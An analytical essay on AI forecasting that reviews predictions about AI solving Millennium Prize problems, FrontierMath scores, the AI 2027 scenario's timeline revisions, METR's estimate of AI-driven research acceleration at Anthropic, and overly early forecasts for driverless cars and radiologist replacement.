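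The question would still need a strict test of correctness, which is presumably why LEAP relied on Clay. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. By He's account, they range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to claims that are wrong. If a company's announcement had been enough to resolve the question, the wrong claims would have counted as successes.

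Lean can now provide most of such a test. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem, but that is much less work than refereeing the whole proof. In 2025, checking a long proof this way would have seemed impractical. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun a multi-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In 2026 Claude did it in eleven days, He reports. The question specified a slow method of verification just before a fast one became available.

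The criteria also need to specify how much human help is acceptable. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal but no two-year wait. An undated copy of the question shows a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof might not count as independent work even after publication, because Alpöge guided the approach until near the end. LEAP's wording allows human help, and five mathematicians would judge what AI contributed.

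Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), does not ask for a date. An undated copy shows that 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. This is a useful measure of how they compared AI with mathematicians, but a forecaster could be right about that and still be decades off on when a problem will be solved.

### Did FrontierMath give enough warning?

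When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the FrontierMath benchmark in *FrontierMath*, AI models solved less than 2% of its problems. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, LEAP told panellists that the best score was 19% and asked what it would be at the starts of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For 2031, the median expert expected 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of experts expected at least 90%.

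| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Below −3.89 |
| April 2025 | 19% | −1.45 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.41 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

AI passed the experts' forecast for 2031 more than four years early. Todd was more optimistic than most and gave 97% for 2030, but the score was within three points of that by September 2026. (Todd also recalls forecasting 32% for the end of 2026, a level that AI had passed a year before.)

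The trend was hard to use when the panel answered because it consisted of two scores five months apart, with the jump from OpenAI's o3 between them. Extending that pace in log-odds would have given more than 90% by the end of 2025, which was far too high. The median expert erred in the other direction, forecasting a rise from 19% to 75% by the start of 2031. That is a gain of about 0.45 in log-odds a year, and AI gained more than twice that in the rest of 2025.

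By January 2026 the evidence was better. Scores had risen by about 1.5 in log-odds a year since April. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about 65% by September 2026 and 75% around the start of 2027, four years earlier than the panel did. The actual score of 94% was well above even this revised trend.

Repairs to the benchmark make the last comparison less exact. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and scores since then use the corrected set. If the problems change, LEAP's criteria require a test on the original April 2025 version. If some of that version's stored answers are wrong, a model could solve those problems correctly and get no credit. The FrontierMath question, too, could therefore resolve in a way that doesn't match what AI can do.

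Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown when AI would solve a Millennium problem. Todd reasonably expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Whoever wrote each FrontierMath problem has already solved it, and a model has to submit only the answer, not a proof. An open problem might be beyond current mathematics, and most of the famous ones require a proof that other people can check.

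Later results show that the gap was real. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable solved about 90% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. By the autumn, AI had also solved ten of the 49 open problems that Epoch AI had collected, five on its own and five with human help. It solved 6 of the 22 problems classed as "moderately interesting", 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". These numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that AI was less likely to solve the more important problems.

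A success rate of around 20% can still be enough, because LEAP's question needed only one of the six remaining Millennium problems to fall. If each had a 10% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one solution would be

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

The true figure would be lower, since solutions to all six depended on the same advances in AI. But forecasters who considered whether AI could solve a typical Millennium problem were answering a harder question than LEAP's.

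Many of the doubters also assumed that a great problem requires a new technique. The Erdős conjecture was resolved with existing ideas from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem did not normally use. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* includes a mathematician's hope that some of its open problems will force AI to invent new methods, and an admission that obscure existing ideas might be enough for others. Litt's argument about missing abilities was wrong in a similar way.

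A much simpler forecast had come closer than the experts' medians. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. He recalls that colleagues took this for a joke, since it rested on two data points, and now considers it too cautious. The method was weak and has produced many bad forecasts, but Szegedy was right to ask how quickly AI had moved from one difficult intellectual task to the next. Panellists who pointed out in 2025 that AI solved under 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier were reasoning from what AI could do at the time, and their evidence was out of date within a year.

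The best time to revise was the summer of 2026. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In August, an internal OpenAI model found the first example of a "non-sofic" group, which mathematicians had sought for about 30 years. The same month, an internal Claude model showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling a question that was about 80 years old. After these results, forecasters no longer had reason to doubt that AI could go beyond known answers and produce new mathematics. By the end of August, a panellist who had given 20% a year earlier had good grounds to rate a proof by 2030 as much more likely than not, while keeping a low probability that Clay would recognise one by 2027.

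## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every task by the end of 2027. Progress fell behind the story during 2025, and the authors moved their forecasts later. In 2026 they moved them earlier three times. Their latest forecast, from November 10, is that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They published reasons for each change, so readers can separate the revisions prompted by events from those prompted by a new method.

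### What the scenario contained

AI 2027, published on April 3, 2025, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help build the next. In early 2026, AI lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it could without AI. This multiplier reaches about 2 by the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. By the end of 2027, its AI surpasses people at everything.

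AI 2027 is more confident about 2025 and 2026 than about later years. Its forecasts for those two years mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the outcome depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 says this stage could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In a note added on November 22, 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years and the possibility that it never happens. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster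 sees a 75% chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out. A reader who declares the forecast wrong if nothing happens in 2027 would be holding the authors to an outcome they never thought likely. Still, they could easily have foreseen this misreading, since they chose the title, called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". The note came more than seven months late.

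### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The table shows how his and Lifland's median dates have changed.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Later than 2027 | 2030 | Superhuman coder |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated coder |
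| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

The milestones differ in difficulty. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This milestone is a little easier to reach than a superhuman coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder, because a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last revision is therefore larger than the gap between the dates.

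In 2025, the forecast dates moved later, mainly because of changes to the forecasting model. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave improved models as the first reason and "slightly slower than expected progress" as the second. A third forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, went from expecting the milestone in three years to expecting it in four.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several causes of the April revision. The authors adopted METR's revised task set and added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept saying that AI would soon automate their work,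 which the authors counted as weak evidence.

Only some of this reflected new developments in AI. The authors shortened their estimate of the doubling time partly because METR's revised tasks gave a faster trend than the old ones. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three working years to one. Opus 4.6 prompted that change, but it is a new opinion about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have confirmed.

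### Grading a scenario by its pace

In February 2026 the authors tested the scenario against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes four steps: write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast events are moving compared with it, and adjust the forecast to match. If events move at a fraction *r* of the scenario's pace, then

$$\text{real months} = \frac{\text{scenario months}}{r}$$

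A stretch of 24 months in the scenario takes 32 months at a pace of 75%, and 37 at 65%.

The authors' overall grade for 2025 was about 65%. The parts varied widely:

- In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
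- The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario. OpenAI got there in October, having started from $300 billion in April, so a rise that takes two months in the scenario took six.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' original model that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph that the authors had originally shared, which contained an error.

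The 65% average also depends on how one combines the predictions, and the same evidence could have supported figures from 58% to 84%. The authors averaged across categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors sensibly avoided giving computing power so much weight, since they are far less certain about what AI will be able to do with it.

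In February, a pace of 65% implied that the change from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if the pace stayed constant. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. The method also assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order, and that the measures it tracks are the ones that determine when AI can automate research.

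By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slowest, and some old predictions about computing power. The authors calculated that at 75% an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives early 2028.

The method did not suit the scenario's figure for how much AI speeds up software research. That figure was far behind schedule, mainly because the authors had since decided that AI had been less helpful in early 2025 than they had thought. They had lowered their estimate of the level, not of its growth, so converting the change into a pace makes it look like slow growth.

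The story itself is harder to grade. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on track, including AI that becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code. They judged their mid-2026 predictions less accurate, because China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario. They also found that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario has gaps of three to nine months. One reader objected that the scenario predicted "frequently" updated models without defining "frequently", so almost any release schedule could fit. FutureSearch found many of the parallels with real events striking, but admitted that there is no way to measure how many of a story's details came true.

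### The timelines model and its three anchors

The dates in the table come partly from the AI Futures Model, which the group released around the start of 2026. It simulates the growth of "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a way to get the same performance from half as much, its effective compute has grown fourfold. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which does more of the coding and research and so improves the algorithms faster. Each author chooses a range for every input, and the model runs many times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a spread of dates.

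The hardest input to choose is the amount of effective compute that an automated coder needs. The model originally estimated it from METR's time horizon alone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, based on how much AI speeds up coding and how much revenue the leading company earns. Each author combines the three methods, called anchors, using their own weights.

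Using the time-horizon anchor requires guessing both the time horizon that an automated coder needs and the shape of the curve leading to it. The table starts from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, the figure in use in April 2026, and a doubling time of four months. In the table, a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
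|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 42 months | 27 months |
| 3 working years | 48 months | 29 months |

Tripling the requirement delays the date by only two to six months, while choosing the other curve changes it by 15 to 19 months. On the second curve, even an infinite time horizon is only 40 months away, so the date is determined by the curve's assumed shape, which the data do little to test. Early critics of the AI 2027 forecast objected to this kind of curve fitting.

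The authors have largely accepted the point. They wrote in August that people disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shorten, and that this leads to vastly different predictions. They added that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland had already set the original forecast at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for unknown mistakes, and in August he still thought that had been right.

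The authors related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was about a year's progress. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder, then extends the trend to that level. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company devotes to customers. The authors expected Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon, so they used five- to sevenfold.

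### Kokotajlo's speed-up calculation

The authors preferred the coding speed-up, partly because it has a more natural finishing point. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the speed-up minus one. If *u*₀ is the present speed-up, *u*₁ is the speed-up from an automated coder and *T* is the doubling time in months, then

$$\text{months remaining} = T\log_2\frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

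Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present speed-up, 20 for an automated coder and five months for the doubling time. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Inputs | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
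| Present speed-up of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The present speed-up matters most here, and researchers disagree widely about it. The value of 1.04 comes from a trial METR (2026) reported in February. An earlier trial had found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In the new trial, developers who returned from the earlier one took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2, and new recruits took 4% less, a speed-up of 1.04. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. But METR believes they understate the speed-up, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it.

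Other evidence points higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median technical worker reported a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work and a threefold increase in speed. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold increase in coding speed. The company also merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes a researcher more than twice as productive, though colleagues at METR disagree.

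The doubling time of five months is also a compromise. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's employee surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting one from each figure gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually large advance in one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and got 3.5 months, then lengthened it to five partly out of respect for other researchers' judgement. The trend in the survey answers is still right if employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but not if growing enthusiasm has made them exaggerate more.

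Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three anchors gave nearly the same date. The anchors share less evidence than three versions of one trend would, but one person chose all their inputs. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and said they had mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

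Three months later, METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up research much more than these inputs implied. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

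The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores had been rising by about 15 points a year and then began rising by about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

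dprkay (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the chart well. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the current rate would be about 24 instead of 29. Growth would still have sped up, but part of the recent gain would come from a jump that need not happen again.

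METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Those factors could have been substantial, because a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found in April that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

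Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR's report is still better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR's staff saw the data and chose the conclusions, but forecasters have to take the most important conclusion largely on trust.

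If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone means improving them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour:

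$$\text{labour speed-up} = (\text{algorithm speed-up})^2$$

A factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are unreliable, and squaring the factor relies on an assumption about how labour and experiments combine.

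### How surprising was the acceleration?

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about a stronger form of acceleration, in which effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier rate. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and expected any speed-up to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

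Anthropic's progress does not meet that definition, but it makes the low forecasts look doubtful. If the company doubled its pace in the year to October 2026, it would have to run at four times the old pace for another year to average three times that pace over the two years. The comparison is loose because the study measured acceleration against 2018–24, while METR measured Anthropic's against March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in that second period, Anthropic is closer to the threshold than this calculation suggests.

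Participants also estimated how new evidence would change their forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. The exact medians mean little, because there were few participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But the superforecasters' answers do indicate what evidence would change their forecasts, and researchers can collect it.

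People who followed AI much more closely were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Kokotajlo had used, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

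### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted its findings into a single input, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The figure matches a simple calculation. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the excess, then

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

The same formula gives 1.2 for the bottom of METR's informal range and 2.6 for the top. For the ratio of 1.4 from all developers' models, it gives 1.3, about what Greenblatt had expected.

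In the authors' model, a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 was very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, fewer than 4% of the simulated paths reached it. To revise the forecast, the authors kept only the paths that matched the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those paths was February 2027. The authors then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which left paths with slower growth and moved the date later.

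Filtering is a legitimate way to update a simulation, but it works best when the model is roughly right and the new measurement is precise. Neither is certain here. A result that the model gave under 4% is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that an unsound model would leave a 30% chance of such a fast speed-up. After seeing it, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to

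$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.30} \approx 35\%$$

Treating 1.7 as exact also gives METR's estimate too much influence. Since the model had strongly favoured lower values and METR's methods allow them, a forecaster who combined the two would settle somewhere below 1.7. The authors did look for reasons why the model had failed, but reached no strong conclusion. They also compared its date with several simpler methods:

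| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping paths with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour speed-up | Mid-2028 |

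Four of the five methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they rely heavily on the recent experience of one company. If Anthropic's progress slows or METR has overestimated it, several of these dates will move together. Three of the simple trends also leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. If that acceleration happens, their dates will be too late.

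The authors all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, and the others had been less confident.

Much of this change is a level revision. Kokotajlo's calculation uses 2 as the present speed-up. Replacing it with 10, Cotra's estimate for researchers, puts an automated coder only 1.1 doublings away. At five months per doubling, the forecast moves from May 2028 to April 2027 with the same assumed growth rate. This substitution mixes research labour with coding, but it illustrates how much the August forecast depended on a starting value that nobody had measured well.

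The authors also calculated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the scenario. By that measure, 24 months of the story had happened in 19, a pace of about 126%. The same measure had been the furthest behind in August, and the swing mostly shows how uncertain its estimates are. A rougher conversion starts from the scenario's assumption that algorithms supply about half of AI progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 means improving them 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier is about 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, which would put reality only a month or two ahead.

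### Longer forecasts and slower reactions

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped produce the timelines forecast published with AI 2027, and its dates were the latest in the group. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay a superhuman coder until 2032. During 2025 the scenario's authors moved their dates later, towards FutureSearch's. In April 2026 FutureSearch moved its own date earlier by only one year, to 2031. Its reviewer thought all three obstacles were real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development much.

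Part of this disagreement comes from forecasting different things rather than from different views about AI. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes government intervention by definition. A forecaster could accept its 2027 date and still expect a later one in practice. The argument about research bottlenecks applies to both kinds of forecast. METR's report weakens that argument, but it is hard to tell by how much because the evidence has been removed.

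Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers have already roughly doubled the pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit, but a shortage could still slow progress later. This uncertainty affects the forecast for AI that can do all white-collar work more than the forecast for the superhuman researcher, because white-collar automation depends on how progress continues after AI research is automated.

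Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the authors were too slow before November and may now have gone too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz argues that people inside the companies had been describing this acceleration for months, so the report should not have been necessary. The authors had noted such statements in April but given them little weight, which was reasonable at the time because company researchers have an interest in the outcome and many other researchers expected slower progress.

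Another complaint is that forecasters who revise this often can never be wrong. Over 19 months the group has published a most likely year of 2027 and medians as late as 2032, so it could point to an earlier forecast that fits almost any outcome between them. The authors reply that they said they would update "in both directions", and they have. They also publish numbers, dates and reasons, and keep the old versions available, so anyone can score the January, August and November forecasts separately. The success of one would not make up for the failure of another.

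The November forecast is the easiest to test because 2027 ends in 13 months, but it applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to do that in September. If companies slow down a little and no superhuman researcher appears, whether the forecast was wrong will depend on what counts as "substantial". The authors would do well to define that numerically before the end of 2027.

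## Predictions that came too early for driverless cars, radiology and AI at work

Forecasters who underestimated what AI would be able to do have often overestimated how soon it would take over a job or an industry. In 2016 Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides by 2021, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within six months. All three predictions came too early. The cars are already five years late, and Anthropic took a little over a year to come close to Amodei's figure for its own code.

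### What companies promised about driverless cars

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that fully autonomous driving was about two years away. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The company opened its first robotaxi service, a small one in Austin, in June 2025.

Lyft's co-founder and president, John Zimmer, made a more detailed promise. He wrote in a September 2016 essay (reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*) that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) lists the steps: autonomous cars on fixed routes in 2017, slow ones on changeable routes in 2018, and autonomous cars for all of Lyft's rides within ten years. In late 2024, three years after the five-year deadline, autonomous cars provided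 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Zimmer had some evidence. Lyft was testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix with General Motors, and Uber was starting to carry passengers around Pittsburgh, as Krisher reported in *Exec* (2016). But these trials could only show that a car usually drove well, and a commercial service needs it to do so almost always. As an invented example, suppose a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles, which is good enough for an impressive demonstration, but a driverless service needs it to go a million miles without help. Reliability would have to improve a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, so if it doubled every year, the service would be about ten years away. A forecaster in 2016 could have asked for the real numbers.

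Rare failures also take a long time to measure. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile driven, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there is a 5% chance of driving about 250 million miles without a death, so a company's cars would have to go that far without one before it could be reasonably sure they were less deadly than human drivers. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven about 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide useful evidence much sooner.

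### Robotaxis in late 2026

In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

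The ban shows that a low average crash rate may not be enough to keep driverless cars on the road. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them, whereas one human driver's mistake at a road closure reveals little about other drivers. Regulators therefore have good reason to act on a handful of incidents, and a forecaster cannot predict their response from the crash rate.

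The service is still growing quickly. Waymo opened in four more cities in February 2026 and was aiming for more than 20 cities and a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles*. In November it had about half that many weekly rides. About one American adult in 14 has ridden in a self-driving car, as Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car*.

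In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what share of US ride-hailing trips would be autonomous in 2027. The question covered cars rated Level 4 or above, which drive themselves without human help, at least within a set area. The median expert forecast was 7.3%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, predicted 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, the share would have to double every year to match Mayland's forecast and triple every year to match the experts'.

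| Share of US ride-hailing trips | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (Mayland) | 0.27% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Tripling every year (median expert) | 0.27% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Rough estimate from Waymo's rides | 0.27% | 0.9% | |

The estimate in the last row assumes that the whole market stayed the same size while Waymo grew from about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 to 500,000. Other companies would add a little to the estimate. Mayland's figure would require growth by a factor of about 2.4 during 2027, and the experts' figure would require a factor of about eight. Waymo has recently grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year, so both forecasts look too high, the experts' by far more.

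Mayland started from the recent doubling, then asked whether optimists had allowed for manufacturing, investment and city-by-city regulation. Mayland compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it can discharge. Mayland also imagined two ways the forecast might fail. Musk might suddenly turn many existing Teslas into robotaxis, or an accident might lead to a regulatory backlash. The first had not happened by October 2026, when Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 3.3 million miles without a supervisor. A backlash that stopped growth for a year would halve a forecast based on doubling and cut one based on tripling to a third.

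Analysts have become much more cautious since 2016. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) predicts that widespread use will come later than earlier forecasts said, for technical, regulatory and economic reasons. S&P Global Mobility (2025) forecasts US sales of about 85,000 autonomous vehicles in 2035, or 0.5% of the market. That could turn out too low, as the solar forecasts did. Even if sales are that low, robotaxis could make enough trips to be a large business, because each one can carry passengers for most of the day. Uber said that the average Waymo car in Austin and Atlanta completed more trips a day than 99% of Uber's human drivers.

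### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. Quartz also quotes him as saying that it "might be 10 years", a period that has now passed, and that people should stop training radiologists immediately.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past decade, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals are also short of technologists to operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*,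 puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 600.

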